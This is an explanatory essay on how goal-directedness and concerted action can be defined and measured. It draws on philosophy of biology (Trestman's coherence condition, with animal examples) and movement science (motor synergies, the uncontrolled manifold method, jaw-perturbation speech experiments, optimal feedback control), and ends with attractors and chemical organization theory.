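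Some candidates for the goal are hard to separate because they lie along a single chain of causes. A peck leads to contact with the grain, contact to swallowing, and swallowing to energy for the bird. Okasha observes that picking one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly conventional, and suspects that the same is true of "the" goal. Experiments can narrow the choice. If a chicken drops a grain and pecks at it again, contact alone wasn't the goal. If it swallows glass beads as readily as wheat, and keeps doing so while it loses weight, its pecking tracks small hard objects more closely than food. But there may be no further fact about whether a normal chicken's goal is to swallow the grain or to get energy from it.

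### What must cohere with what

Trestman's solution, coherent dynamical convergence, requires coherence as well as the familiar plasticity and persistence. The whole pattern of convergence, rather than each single act, has to fit with the rest of the system's behaviour, so one clumsy peck doesn't count against a chicken that usually hits its grain.

Under this requirement, one could sensibly say that the mirror-pecking bird is trying to eat and keeps failing, much as Ehring's bird of prey keeps failing to kill. The mirror-pecking bird walks to places where there is grain, lowers its head when it sees some and makes swallowing movements after each peck. All of this would fit with eating, and none of it makes use of the beak landing on the mirror-image spot. Similarly, an ordinary chicken's walking, swallowing and resting after a meal fit with getting grain, and nothing it does makes use of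 the dents.

For two behaviours to "fit", they must do more than occur in the same animal without contradiction, because everything an animal does passes that test. They must also do more than regularly occur together. A chicken that eats grain and goes to roost also leaves dents in the yard and droppings under the perch, and these by-products occur together as reliably as the eating and roosting. If regular association were enough, the by-products would form a coherent set of their own.

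A causal reading works better, and Trestman's vocabulary suggests one. He calls a result robust if it is hard to disrupt, and says that anything that makes it more robust buffers it. His example is antifreeze, which protects a car's cooling system against cold. Two patterns of behaviour could then count as coherent if one makes the other's result more robust. Suppose that a hungry chicken can escape a fox only if the coop is within 25 metres, while a well-fed one can escape from 40. Eating lets the bird reach safety from a wider range of starting points, and reaching safety lets it eat again the next day, but the dents don't help with either.

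On this reading, coherence comes in degrees, and no particular degree stands out as the point at which a goal begins. A meal might extend the chicken's escape range by 15 metres or by 1, and a behaviour might support many of the animal's other behaviours or only a few.

Complete coherence would be too much to demand. Trestman mentions animals that go for long periods without needing food, and others that disregard their own safety to defend a colony or their young. A bird that flies at a fox near its nest makes its own escape less likely, yet the attack is clearly goal-directed. The simplest position is that systems are goal-directed in degrees, and that a convergence with no support from the rest of a system's behaviour ranks very low. This makes borderline cases unavoidable, but the account would have them anyway, because plasticity and persistence also come in degrees.

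### Does coherence presuppose goals?

A definition of goal-directedness that relied on coherence would be circular if "coherent" meant "serving the same goals". Pecking would count as goal-directed because it fits with the goal of staying alive, but staying alive would itself need to qualify as a goal. Tugby finds a similar problem in attempts to define goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances, where it is hard to avoid counterexamples without making the definition circular or trivial. He compares this with the difficulty philosophers had in defining fragility and other dispositions in a similar way.

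The causal reading avoids the circularity, because an investigator can measure how far a chicken can flee without calling escape a goal. But it is easier to satisfy. A lake keeps the air around it from becoming very cold, and the milder air helps keep the lake from freezing. Each makes the other's state more robust, though neither has a goal. Orthogonality would have to exclude this pair, since physical law fixes how water and air exchange heat. At least on this reading, then, Trestman's coherence can only supplement the earlier condition.

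Another solution is to start from one result that needs no further support, such as the system's own continued existence. Barandiaran and Rama take this approach in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They treat goals as temporary attractors in an animal's behaviour and link them, through relations of means and end, to the maintenance of the animal's whole organization of perceiving and acting. They also require an action to begin in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or change strategy along the way, and to end appropriately, either when the animal registers success and moves on or when it gives up in a way that makes sense given the rest of its behaviour.

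The requirement about endings would help with the case of the mirror-pecking bird. A normal chicken picks up a grain, swallows it and moves on to another. The mirror-pecking bird reaches its supposed target every time, but if it then keeps pecking at the same grain's mirror image, it gives no sign of having got what it was after. The drawback of this approach is that it ties goals closely to living, self-maintaining systems. A heat-seeking missile changes course to follow its target, as Tugby describes, but destroys itself on success. Nagel and the cyberneticists wanted their accounts to include such machines.

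It is also hard to identify a goal when the behaviour fails to achieve it. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat's posture is as consistent with hunting a bird as with hunting a mouse. Even if it would have pounced on a mouse, it might well have pounced on a bird too, so this doesn't settle which one it was waiting for. Its other behaviour is more informative. If the cat ignored the sparrows in the hedge, walked straight to the hole when it heard scratching inside, and returned there after someone carried it away, then waiting for a mouse fits with what it did before and after. This is good evidence of the cat's goal, but only if the observer already has some idea of what cats generally do about mice.

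Convergence seems to be the wrong idea for goals that are impossible to reach, such as that of an inventor who spends her life trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. Trestman replies that a system probably can't aim at something the laws of nature forbid unless it represents that goal explicitly, because aiming at the impossible takes imagination. If so, the inventor is not a counterexample to an account of implicit goals. He adds that if there were some other way to aim at the impossible, it might call for a second sense of "goal-directedness" alongside his own, and that this second sense would threaten his only if it could include the cases his covers.

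The reply doesn't cover a machine that fails at something possible. Tugby recalls a device whose corrections are so strong that it overshoots its target every time and never recovers. It isn't enough to say that the device would hit the target if its corrections were weaker, because a great many machines would hit a target if someone rebuilt them. The account would need to specify which changes leave the goal the same. Coherence offers little help if overshooting is all the device ever does.

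### Lone behaviours and harmful ones

A system with only one behaviour is a difficult case for Trestman even when it succeeds. Suppose a mechanical chicken with a camera strikes any grain within reach and does nothing else, so its pecking has no other behaviour to fit with. If the pecking counts as coherent because nothing conflicts with it, a second machine that strikes the mirror-image spot is equally coherent, and the coherence requirement can't distinguish the two. If the pecking counts as incoherent because nothing supports it, then the Watt governor and the household thermostat don't have goals either.

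Dividing the machine's activity more finely would give it several behaviours that could cohere, but it would not distinguish this machine from the mirror-striking one. Turning the camera, swinging the neck and closing the beak might count as separate behaviours, each of which makes the others more effective. The mirror-striking machine makes the same movements, though, and they support one another just as well in reaching the wrong spot. This may not be a serious difficulty for Trestman, since he argues chiefly that the notion is useful in biology and cognitive science, and no animal does only one thing. It is more serious for anyone who wants to apply his definition to simple machines or chemical systems.

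An otherwise coherent animal can also harm itself, and whether the harmful behaviour is goal-directed varies from case to case. A reed warbler feeding a young cuckoo in its nest brings insects at a rate that depends on the chick's calls. Its hunting, flights back to the nest and defence of the nest all support the feeding. The behaviour harms the warbler's own reproduction, but Trestman can accept that it is goal-directed because he separates a behaviour's goal from its evolutionary function. The warbler's implicit goal could be to feed whatever is begging in its nest, while the function of feeding is to raise its own young.

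A moth that circles a lamp converges on it, coming back when a draught blows it away, but the circling supports nothing else the moth does and leaves it less able to feed or mate. A coherence requirement would deny that the moth has the goal of being near the lamp, and that seems right. A laboratory rat that presses a lever for a drug and neglects its food damages the rest of its life at least as much as the lamp damages the moth's. Yet the rat may learn where the lever is, run round a barrier to reach it and press faster when the doses get smaller, so it would be odd to say that it had no goal.

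Trestman could answer that the rat represents the drug and so has an explicit goal. That may be true, but then the causal account does not cover one of the clearest examples of an animal pursuing something. The alternative is to require coherence only with some substantial part of the animal's behaviour. The rat's searching, learning and pressing support one another, even though together they interfere with its eating. The rat would then meet the criterion, but the verdict would depend on how much of its behaviour an observer considers. The weaker requirement also allows for conflict between a single agent's goals, which the demand for one coherent whole tends to hide.

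### From coherent behaviour to cooperating parts

Trestman's requirement enters the literature on concerted action through a paraphrase by Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*. They give the definition as "coherent dynamical coherence", where the second "coherence" is evidently a slip for "convergence". They explain the dynamical part as something close to equifinality. The coherent part, they say, requires coherence with the rest of the system's dynamics, and they add that "different parts should work together".

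The first of these explanations is faithful to Trestman, and the addition goes further. The mirror-pecking chicken shows why they aren't equivalent. Its eyes, neck and beak work together well. If someone tilts its body, the neck can bend further so that the beak still lands in the mirror-image spot. But the result these parts produce together doesn't fit with the rest of the chicken's behaviour. Conversely, an ordinary chicken's pecking in the morning and roosting at night can be coherent with each other without any two parts coordinating at the same moment.

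Busseniers and colleagues also introduce the definition by remarking that a system usually brings its different goals into agreement so that each can foster the others. This is plausible as an observation about goal-directed systems, but as a definition it would be circular because it presupposes goals. Within a few sentences, they require coherence first of goals, then of the system's dynamics, and then of its parts.

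The shift is easier to understand given their subject, networks of chemical reactions. A substance in such a network does little except take part in reactions, so the network's parts and its behaviour are hard to separate. They are easy to separate in an animal, and each needs its own evidence. An investigator can test whether a chicken's eyes and neck work together in a peck by tilting the bird's body and seeing whether the neck compensates. Finding out whether pecking coheres with the rest of the chicken's behaviour requires watching what it does for the rest of the day.

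## Hand and speech movements: measuring whether parts compensate for each other

Tilting a chicken shows how its neck compensates during a single peck. People will repeat a movement hundreds of times when asked, so researchers can also look for compensation in the small differences between repetitions. In the 1920s the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded skilled workers striking with a hammer. No two strokes were identical, but the joints of the arm varied more between strokes than the end of the hammer did.

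This is surprising because errors in separate joints would normally add up. Suppose the shoulder, elbow and wrist each vary enough to move the end of the hammer by about 1 centimetre. If they vary independently, the end should vary by about 1.7 centimetres (the square root of 1² + 1² + 1²). If it varies by only half a centimetre, the elbow or wrist must usually compensate when the shoulder goes too far.

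In movement science, a motor synergy is a set of body parts that vary together to keep a result stable. (Informational synergy is different. It is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone.) *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* describes two functions of synergies in Bernstein's work. They sort many muscles and joints into a few groups, so the nervous system has less to control, and they keep important results stable by varying the parts' contributions together.

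Grouping alone is weak evidence of concerted action. If one nerve signal always switches on the same six muscles, they act together because they share a cause, and none of them has to compensate for another's failure. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with cats standing on a tilting surface. Three joint angles in each leg varied by around 30 degrees but stayed close to a flat plane when plotted against one another, so any two of them roughly predicted the third. This clear pattern does not show whether the coordination kept anything steady.

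### Variation that matters and variation that doesn't

In 1999 John Scholz and Gregor Schöner published a way to measure what Bernstein had seen. Their method separates trial-to-trial variation that leaves the result unchanged from variation that alters it. It works only if there are more parts than the task needs, since otherwise no part could vary without changing the result. Movement scientists used to treat the extra parts as a problem for the nervous system, which would have to pick one solution out of infinitely many. Mark Latash, who has done much to develop the method, calls them abundance instead of redundancy. According to *Clarifying the Biomechanical Concept of Coordination Through Comparison With Coordination*, Latash and his colleagues think the nervous system allows a family of adequate solutions and so doesn't have to find the best one.

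Suppose a woman presses on two sensors with two fingers and has to keep the total force at 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. In five trials the forces are (8, 12), (9, 11), (10, 10), (11, 9) and (12, 8). On a graph of one finger's force against the other's, these trials lie on a sloping line where every point gives a total of 20. Scholz and Schöner call such a set of equivalent combinations the uncontrolled manifold. A manifold is a line, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and this one is "uncontrolled" because the nervous system supposedly doesn't need to correct movement along it.

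Let d₁ and d₂ be the two fingers' deviations from their average of 10 newtons. The deviation along the line is (d₁ − d₂)/√2, and the deviation across it is (d₁ + d₂)/√2. In the first trial, d₁ is −2 and d₂ is 2, so the trial lies on the line, 2.8 newtons from the centre. Over all five trials, the variance, which is the average squared deviation, is 4 along the line and 0 across it. A real person might produce variances of 3 along the line and 1 across it, a ratio of 3. Researchers usually interpret a ratio above 1 as evidence of a synergy that stabilizes the total.

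Four fingers can redistribute force among themselves in three independent ways without changing the total, and can change the total in only one. Researchers therefore divide each share of the variance by its number of dimensions. Without this step, four fingers that varied independently would seem coordinated, because three quarters of their variance would leave the total unchanged.

An arm takes more calculation, because the position of the hand isn't a simple sum of joint angles. The investigator works out how far the hand moves when each joint turns slightly from its average position. These rates form a table called the Jacobian matrix, J. Small joint changes Δθ move the hand by about JΔθ, so the hand stays where it was when JΔθ = 0. For the two fingers, J is (1, 1), and the equation becomes d₁ + d₂ = 0. The parts can also be whole groups of muscles. *A methodological scoping review on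 EMG processing and synergy-based results* gives the example of a standing person whose muscle groups vary together while the centre of pressure under the feet stays steady.

The method can also help identify a goal, which was difficult with the chicken whose pecks both brought in grain and made dents. Sternad and colleagues describe a study by Scholz, Schöner and Latash of people aiming a pistol. The researchers compared two results the arm might be stabilizing, the direction of the barrel and the arm's centre of mass. More of the variation in the joints left the barrel's direction unchanged than left the centre of mass unchanged, so the barrel's direction was the better candidate for the goal. In the finger example, an investigator who guessed that the goal was equal pressure from both fingers would find all the variance in the direction that makes the pressures unequal.

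### The shuffle test

A simpler test estimates how much the result would vary if each part behaved as it did, but independently of the others. The investigator keeps the first finger's forces in order and randomly re-pairs the second finger's forces with them. Each finger still produces the same five forces, so its own variation is unchanged. The table shows one such re-pairing.

| Trial | First finger | Second finger | Total | Second finger, re-paired | New total |
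|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 9 | 21 |

This re-pairing raises the variance of the total from 0 to 4. Other re-pairings give different values, but their average is also 4, because each finger has a variance of 2 and the variances of independent quantities add. In Scholz and Schöner's terms, the variance was 4 along the line and is now 2 along it and 2 across it. There are 120 ways to pair the five forces of one finger with the five of the other, and only the original pairing gives a total of 20 every time. If the fingers' forces were unrelated, that pairing would occur by chance about once in 120 attempts.

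The shuffle test is therefore good evidence against chance. It would also detect parts that do the same job without adjusting to each other, as the five pumps in the cellar did before they had float switches. But it can't rule out fixed linkage. A seesaw would pass the test, because one end rises as the other sinks, so their average height stays constant, and re-pairing the heights would make it vary. The test can't rule out a common cause either. The woman's brain might send a fixed total drive to her hand, where it divides unevenly and differently on each trial. Her forces would still add up to 20, but if someone suddenly lifted one finger off its sensor, the other would press no harder.

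The test can also miss coordination. If both fingers tire over a long session, their forces fall together and the total drifts downward. Random re-pairing breaks up this shared decline, so the re-paired totals vary less, which can hide trial-to-trial compensation between the fingers. Re-pairing only trials that are close together in time reduces the problem.

### Pulling the jaw

To find out whether one part responds to another, an investigator has to disturb one of them. Speech suits this test because the jaw, lips and tongue work together on nearly every sound and can reach the same result in different ways. In 1975 John Folkins and James Abbs put an unexpected load on speakers' jaws as the lips were closing for a "p". The lips still closed every time, apparently because they, and especially the upper lip, moved further and faster than usual.

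In Haskins Laboratories' *Status Report on Speech Research* (1983), J. A. Scott Kelso and Betty Tuller point out that the parts that compensated weren't directly attached to the part Folkins and Abbs had disturbed. But a fixed reflex from the jaw to the lips could have produced the same movement. If so, a pull on the jaw should bring the lips together whatever the speaker was saying. If the lips and jaw were working together to produce the sound, the response should change with the sound.

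Kelso and Tuller tested this with Eric Vatikiotis-Bateson and Carol Fowler, and the four published the full work in 1984. The speaker said either "bab" or "baz", with the vowel of "cat". On a quarter of the trials, which the speaker couldn't predict, a motor pulled on the jaw for a second and a half with a force of 5.88 newtons, the weight of 600 grams. An optical system tracked lights on the lips and jaw, and electrodes recorded activity in the muscles of the lips and tongue.

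The final "b" of "bab" requires closed lips. When the motor pulled on the jaw, both lips moved further and faster and closed at the normal time. The final "z" of "baz" requires a narrow gap between the tongue and the palate. When the motor pulled at the same point in the jaw's movement, the lips did not actively compensate. Instead, the tongue moved further than usual to make up for the lowered jaw, and its muscles became much more active. These responses began 15 to 30 milliseconds after the pull.

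The Haskins Laboratories account refers to "the subject" and doesn't give the number of speakers, so the experiment is much better evidence that such responses occur than of how common or large they are. The contrast has some independent support. *The FACTS model of speech motor control*, a paper presenting a computer model of speech, cites several studies in which the upper lip compensated for a load on the jaw during "b" or "p" but not during "f" or "z".

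The contrast between the two sounds is stronger evidence than any correlation between the lips and the jaw. A correlation could come from the tissue that joins them or from one command that drives both. But the pull and the speaker's anatomy were the same for both sounds, so a fixed connection between jaw and lips can't by itself explain why the lips responded only in "bab". The responses also suited the sounds. Closing the lips during a "z" would have ruined it, and raising the tongue would not have helped a "b". Fever provides similar evidence, since a feverish patient and a runner at the same temperature respond in opposite ways.

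Passive mechanics may explain part of the response. The lips, jaw and tongue pull on one another, and stiff tissue springs back without input from the nervous system. Kelso and his colleagues recorded some compensatory movement without a change in muscle activity. The lip muscles are also more tense when a speaker closes the lips for a "b" than during a "z", so the same pull might have different mechanical effects. The increase in tongue muscle activity is harder to explain this way.

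A cat's leg can also respond to the same stimulus in different ways. In another 1975 experiment, Hans Forssberg, Sten Grillner and Serge Rossignol studied walking in cats with severed spinal cords. When they touched a paw lightly or gave it a weak shock while it was in the air, the leg bent abruptly, as though to clear an obstacle. When they did the same while the paw was on the ground, the leg straightened more strongly. Bending it at that point would make a walking cat fall. The reaction depends on the phase of the step, and the spinal cord can produce it without the brain. This is less direct evidence about goals than the speech experiment, because the cat's legs were walking in both cases, while the speaker was trying to make different sounds.

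### Speed and control in advance

Arguments about what controls the lips and tongue have relied heavily on how fast they respond. USC's *Evidence for Coordinative Structures*, a university teaching page, infers from a response time of about 20 milliseconds that the parts cooperate directly, since an "executive" in the brain would have no time to manage them. A person certainly can't notice the pull on the jaw and decide how to respond in that time, but the brain could have prepared the response beforehand. When the speaker gets ready to say "bab", her brain might make the pathway from the jaw to the lips more sensitive, and when she gets ready to say "baz", it might do the same for the pathway to the tongue. A fast local reflex would then produce the right response for either sound.

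Other research on muscles makes this plausible. *Tool use ability depends on understanding of functional dynamics* cites evidence that commands from the brain seem to change the muscle length at which a response begins, rather than directly specify the force or path of a movement. Fever shifts thresholds in much the same way, with each loop still responding on its own but at a new temperature. If speech works similarly, the preparation is central and the compensation is local, and we can't tell much from the speed of the response about which matters more.

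Kelso and Tuller wanted to explain movement with as little reliance on a central controller as possible. In the Haskins Laboratories report, they compare a limb moving to a target with a weight on a spring, which settles at the same place wherever someone releases it. Nothing has to measure the error or compare it with a target. This comparison is a problem for a theory of goals, because a weight on a spring has no goal. The speech experiment is less open to this objection, since the same jaw, lips and tongue reorganize themselves when the speaker wants a different sound.

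### How complete the compensation is

Kelso and Tuller also asked five people to say vowels with a block between their teeth to hold the jaw still. They anaesthetized the jaw joint, numbed the inside of the mouth and played loud noise to mask the speakers' voices. They measured the first two formants, the resonant frequencies that largely distinguish one vowel from another, at the first pulse of the voice, when a speaker has hardly had time to correct the sound by ear. The formants didn't differ from those of normal speech. According to the Haskins Laboratories report, it was probably impossible to remove all sensation. But if the finding is right, the tongue took up a new position that suited the fixed jaw with very little feedback about the vowel.

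By contrast, *Incomplete compensation without further adaptation* reports a more recent experiment with many more speakers, in which people speaking with a bite block in masking noise compensated only partly and didn't improve as they continued. According to its introduction, earlier studies typically had fewer than ten speakers and may have been too small to detect such effects.

Finding no significant difference among five speakers is poor evidence that compensation is complete. Suppose, for example, that a block shifts a formant by 20 hertz on average, and that individual speakers' shifts have a standard deviation of 30 hertz. With five speakers, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 37 hertz either side of the average shift, so an experimenter would probably find no significant difference. With 50 speakers, it would extend only about 9 hertz either side, and the shift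 would be clear.

Parts can compensate for each other without fully cancelling a disturbance, as when the runner's sweat glands made up for her skin vessels but she still ended up slightly warmer. The larger study is evidence against the stronger claim that the tongue and jaw automatically produce exactly the same sound despite the disturbance. The masking noise kept the speakers from hearing the remaining error, which may partly explain why they didn't improve.

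### Coordination that depends on the coordinates

With both ways of measuring variation, the result can depend on how an investigator describes the parts with numbers, a weakness that does not show up in the finger example. There is often more than one reasonable description. An elbow's position, for example, can be the angle between the upper arm and the forearm, or the forearm's direction relative to the room. Both descriptions are complete, and an investigator can calculate either from the other, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about coordination.

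In a hypothetical puppet, the forearm hangs freely from the elbow. A draught swings the forearm a little and a child moves the upper arm a little, so the directions of the two segments vary independently, each with a variance of 4 square degrees. The investigator is interested in the forearm's direction. If she measures both segments relative to the room, the variance that affects this result is 4 and the variance that doesn't is also 4. The ratio of the second to the first is 1, which gives no sign of coordination. If she replaces the forearm's direction with the elbow angle, which is the forearm's direction minus the upper arm's, a 3-degree rise in the upper arm lowers the elbow angle by 3 degrees, because the forearm stays where it was. The variance that affects the result is then 2 and the variance that doesn't is 10, a ratio of 5.

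The shuffle test's result also depends on which variables are used to describe the arm. When a dangling arm's upper-arm and forearm directions are re-paired, the variance of the forearm's direction stays at 4, but re-pairing the upper arm's direction with the elbow angle raises it to 12. The second result would wrongly suggest that the arm is skilfully holding its forearm vertical.

Sternad and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated person who points at a line, using an upper arm and forearm each 40 centimetres long. They generated 500 hand positions scattered equally in every direction around a point on the line, so the hand had no tendency to stay on it. When they measured the angles of both segments from a fixed reference, the variance that didn't move the hand off the line was 102 per cent of the variance that did. When they used the elbow angle instead, the figure was 227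 per cent, which an investigator would ordinarily report as evidence of a synergy.

They also argue more generally that shifting, rotating and rescaling the axes can always equalize the variation in two directions, unless the data don't vary at all in some direction, as in the perfect finger example. In principle, then, nearly any finding of this kind depends on assuming that the investigator's axes are the ones that matter to the nervous system. Using the same unit for every joint doesn't solve this problem, because 30 degrees may be the whole range of one joint and half the range of another.

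Sternad and her colleagues prefer an alternative that measures how much different kinds of variation worsen the result, such as the distance by which a ball misses its target. Part of this method also re-pairs the recorded values, searching for the pairing that would have given the smallest average error. The improvement is recorded as the cost of poor covariation. In the pointing simulation, this cost was 4.25 millimetres with one description of the elbow and 0.08 with the other, so it also depends on the coordinates. The costs of the average position and the overall amount of scatter were the same with both descriptions.

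In practice the problem may be less severe for changes over time. Sternad and colleagues reanalysed 2,880 throws that one expert made over 16 days in a game where a ball on a tether swings round a post to hit a target. They described each release first by the hand's angle and speed of rotation, and then by its velocity in two directions. The two descriptions gave different costs at first, but the costs followed similar trends as the thrower improved, and the differences shrank. One thrower's results can't establish a rule, but comparing a person's results before and after practice seems safer than taking a single ratio as proof of coordination.

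The choice of coordinates is easier to defend for the two fingers than for the arm. The investigator can push one finger without pushing the other, so the fingers are suitable parts for the test. If each trial were instead described by the first finger's force and the total, re-pairing those numbers across trials would leave the total at 20 every time, and the test would miss the coordination. But the total isn't a part of the hand. The right coordinates for the arm are less obvious, because some muscles cross only the elbow, others cross both the elbow and the shoulder, and gravity's effect on each segment depends on the segment's orientation in the room.

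The jaw experiment largely avoids the difficulty. Whether the lips meet doesn't depend on how angles are defined, and neither does the sharp rise in tongue muscle activity after a pull during "baz". A disturbance could also show that the puppet's parts don't compensate for each other. If someone pushed its forearm aside while holding its upper arm still, gravity alone would bring the forearm back, and the upper arm would contribute nothing.

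### Correcting only the errors that matter

In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan offered a different explanation of Bernstein's observation. In their theory, optimal feedback control, the nervous system continually estimates what the body is doing and makes the corrections that best serve the task for the least effort. Correcting a harmless error takes effort and gains nothing, so the best policy, called the minimal intervention principle, is to leave it alone. Variation then accumulates only where it is harmless, and Sternad and colleagues confirm that this policy can produce the same pattern that Scholz and Schöner look for.

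The finger task makes the reasoning concrete. Let e be the error in the total force, and let u₁ and u₂ be the corrections to the two fingers. Suppose the controller minimizes

(e + u₁ + u₂)² + 0.5(u₁² + u₂²),

where the first term penalizes the error that remains and the second penalizes effort. The solution is to change each finger by −0.4e. If the fingers are pressing with 12 and 9 newtons, the total is 1 newton too high, and each finger eases off by 0.4. The total falls to 20.2, while the difference between the fingers stays at 3. A controller that returned each finger to 10 would have to lower one by 2 newtons and raise the other by 1, which takes far more effort for a small gain in accuracy.

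Over time this policy produces a synergy. Suppose each finger starts at 10 newtons and is disturbed independently, with a variance of 1, before every correction. By the tenth disturbance, the difference between the forces has a variance of 20, because nothing has corrected it, while the total has a variance of only about 2. Scholz and Schöner's method would give a ratio of nearly 10, even though the controller has no rule for keeping the fingers in any particular relation.

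Other mechanisms can give a similar result. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* (Martin, Reimann and Schöner, 2019) builds on an earlier model in which a neural process turns a planned hand path into planned joint paths, and keeps the joint combinations that move the hand separate from those that don't. So researchers can't identify the mechanism from the structure of the variation.

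The jaw experiment doesn't identify the mechanism either. The *FACTS* model controls a simulated vocal tract by estimating its current state and correcting departures from a task such as closing the lips. When its designers pulled the simulated jaw down, the model responded as human speakers do. If the task was to close the lips, it lowered the upper lip further and raised the lower one. Kelso and Tuller had argued that responses specific to a sound were evidence against fixed feedback loops. They were right, but a feedback controller whose corrections depend on the task can also produce those responses.

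Optimal feedback control explains how parts come to be coordinated. The theory makes it unnecessary to suppose a special bond between the fingers or the lips that exists apart from any controller, but concerted action doesn't require such a bond. Fingers under Todorov and Jordan's controller still act in concert. When the first finger presses too hard, the second eases off, even though it was doing nothing wrong, and this helps keep the total near 20 newtons. The controller is part of the person, so the adjustment doesn't have an outside cause.

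The theory doesn't explain what makes something a goal, because the modeller writes the goal into the quantity that the controller minimizes. An investigator who chooses this quantity after observing a movement can make almost any movement count as optimal. The theory is more informative when the goal is known beforehand, because it then predicts when parts should stop compensating for each other.

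The same woman could do two tasks with the same two fingers. In one she keeps their total force at 20 newtons, and in the other she keeps each finger at 10. The forces can be identical in both tasks before any disturbance. If a motor adds 1 newton to the first finger's force, the controller in the first task lowers the force of each finger by 0.4 newtons. In the second task, with the same penalty for effort, it lowers the first finger's force by about 0.67 newtons and does not change the second's. If her second finger reduced its force by the same amount in both tasks, the investigator would have reason to suspect a fixed link between the fingers.

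## Reaction networks and digital patterns: coordination as a stable state

The point where Kelso and Tuller's weight on a spring comes to rest is called an attractor in mathematics. Heylighen says attractors explain several features of goal-directedness, including concerted action. But a single weight has no parts that could act together, so it isn't obvious how attractors could explain coordination.

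### Attractors and basins

A system's state is the list of values of its variables at one moment, and its state space is the set of all states it could be in. For a mixture of three chemicals, a state is a list of three concentrations. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) defines an attractor as a region of state space that a system can enter but not leave. The attractor's basin is the set of states that lead to the attractor.

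An attractor can be a pattern of movement as well as a state of rest. The pendulum of a wound clock soon returns to its usual swing after a nudge, but if someone slows it almost to a standstill, the clock's mechanism no longer drives it and it stops. Swinging and standing still are both attractors, each with its own basin. The larger the basin, the larger the disturbances the system can recover from.

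Few real systems have attractors in the strict sense, because some outside event can always push a system out of the attractor. For systems subject to chance, *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* therefore treats attraction as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that the system enters a region minus the probability that it leaves.

### From attractor to concerted action

Heylighen proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, which means the system can stay there only while energy or material flows through it. The swinging clock meets this definition as long as someone winds it, but a marble at the bottom of a bowl doesn't, because it stays there without any supply of energy.

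Four of his five features follow almost immediately. Equifinality and plasticity follow because a basin contains many starting points, from which different routes lead to the same attractor. Persistence follows because a disturbed system returns to the attractor as long as it is still inside the basin. This return also reduces the deviation, as negative feedback does, although some systems first move further away.

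According to CLEA's account of the research programme, a large basin ensures concerted action. The size of a basin concerns how far a system can be pushed and still return, so it takes more steps to explain how the parts behave. One possible reconstruction of the argument starts from a system with several components, whose state includes a value for each. An attractor of this system is a combination of values, or a set of combinations. When something disturbs one component, the whole state leaves the attractor. If the state is still in the basin, the combined later changes in all the components bring it back.

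"Taken together" may mean very little. Three marbles in three bowls in three different houses have a joint attractor, in which all three lie at the bottom of their bowls. Its basin includes every combination in which no marble escapes from its bowl. If a child nudges one marble, the trio returns to its attractor, but the other two marbles play no part in this. Requiring the attractor to be far from equilibrium doesn't rule out such cases, because three wound clocks in three houses would behave the same way.

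Nothing in the definition of an attractor makes its components complementary, so complementarity has to come from how they affect one another. Heylighen (2026) describes such a relation in *Relational Agency and the New Paradigm for Prosocial Organization*, where he writes that synergy arises in cooperation when one agent's actions enable others to act or strengthen what they are already doing. Nobody has to plan this or intend to help. Chemical reactions in one flask can therefore have this relation, unlike marbles in separate houses.

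### A network that loses one of its substances

Busseniers and colleagues give a small example with three substances and three reactions. Substance a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. The table shows what happens when different sets of these substances are present.

| Substances present | Reactions that can run | New substance produced | Substance never replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
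| a | a → b | b | a |
| a, b | a → b, b → c | c | a |
| a, b, c | all three | none | a |
| b, c | b → c, c → b | none | none |

A set of substances is closed if the reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set. The set {a, b, c} is closed, but it doesn't last, because reactions use up a and none makes it. If a flask starts with 60 units of a, 20 of b and 10 of c, and b and c turn into each other equally readily, it ends with 45 units of b, 45 of c and no a. The set {b, c} is also closed, and its reactions replace everything they use.

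The amounts produced also matter. In another example from the same work, two units of a combine to make one of b, and each unit of b turns back into one of a. Each substance has a reaction that produces it, but 100 units of a make only 50 of b, which make only 50 of a. Busseniers and colleagues call such a set semi-self-maintaining. A set is fully self-maintaining only if all its reactions can run at rates that keep every substance from declining. A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an organization. *Chemical Organization Theory* (Peter and Ibrahim, 2026) reviews the theory built around this concept.

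Each reaction in {b, c} makes what the other uses, so the two serve each other in a material sense. If a chemist blocks the reaction from c to b, the remaining b turns into c, and then the reaction from b to c stops too. The reactions also contribute different things, so they are complementary in a way that the marbles are not.

Busseniers and colleagues describe the same facts in terms of goals. Each substance has the goal of remaining present, reactions that consume it are disturbances, and reactions that produce it are actions toward the goal. These goals often conflict, because making c uses up b, but in a self-maintaining set they "have become coordinated". This description adds little to the arithmetic condition, which is only that the reactions can make each substance at least as fast as they use it.

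A cycle of this kind also compensates for some disturbances. If b turns into c twice as readily as c turns into b, 30 units settle as 10 of b and 20 of c. If a chemist then adds 6 units of b, the 36 units settle as 12 of b and 24 of c. The ratio returns to its old value but the total stays at 36, so if the cycle has a goal, it is to maintain the ratio.

Similarly, glucose molecules dissolved in water switch between two ring shapes until about 36 per cent have one shape and 64 per cent the other. The two forms are an organization, even though the solution is at equilibrium in a sealed jar. The definition of an organization therefore doesn't require it to be far from equilibrium, so Heylighen has to add that requirement for goals separately.

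### Organizations whose members don't cooperate

Suppose the flask also contains substances d and e, which turn into each other but never react with b or c. The set {b, c, d, e} is closed and self-maintaining, so it is an organization, even though its two halves do not interact. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* identifies systems with organizations, which avoids having to decide in advance which substances belong to a system, and finds a basic form of goal in them. But here {b, c}, {d, e} and the full set are all organizations. Busseniers and colleagues mention mathematical methods for separating a network into independent parts. An investigator would need to apply one before treating an organization as evidence that its members work together.

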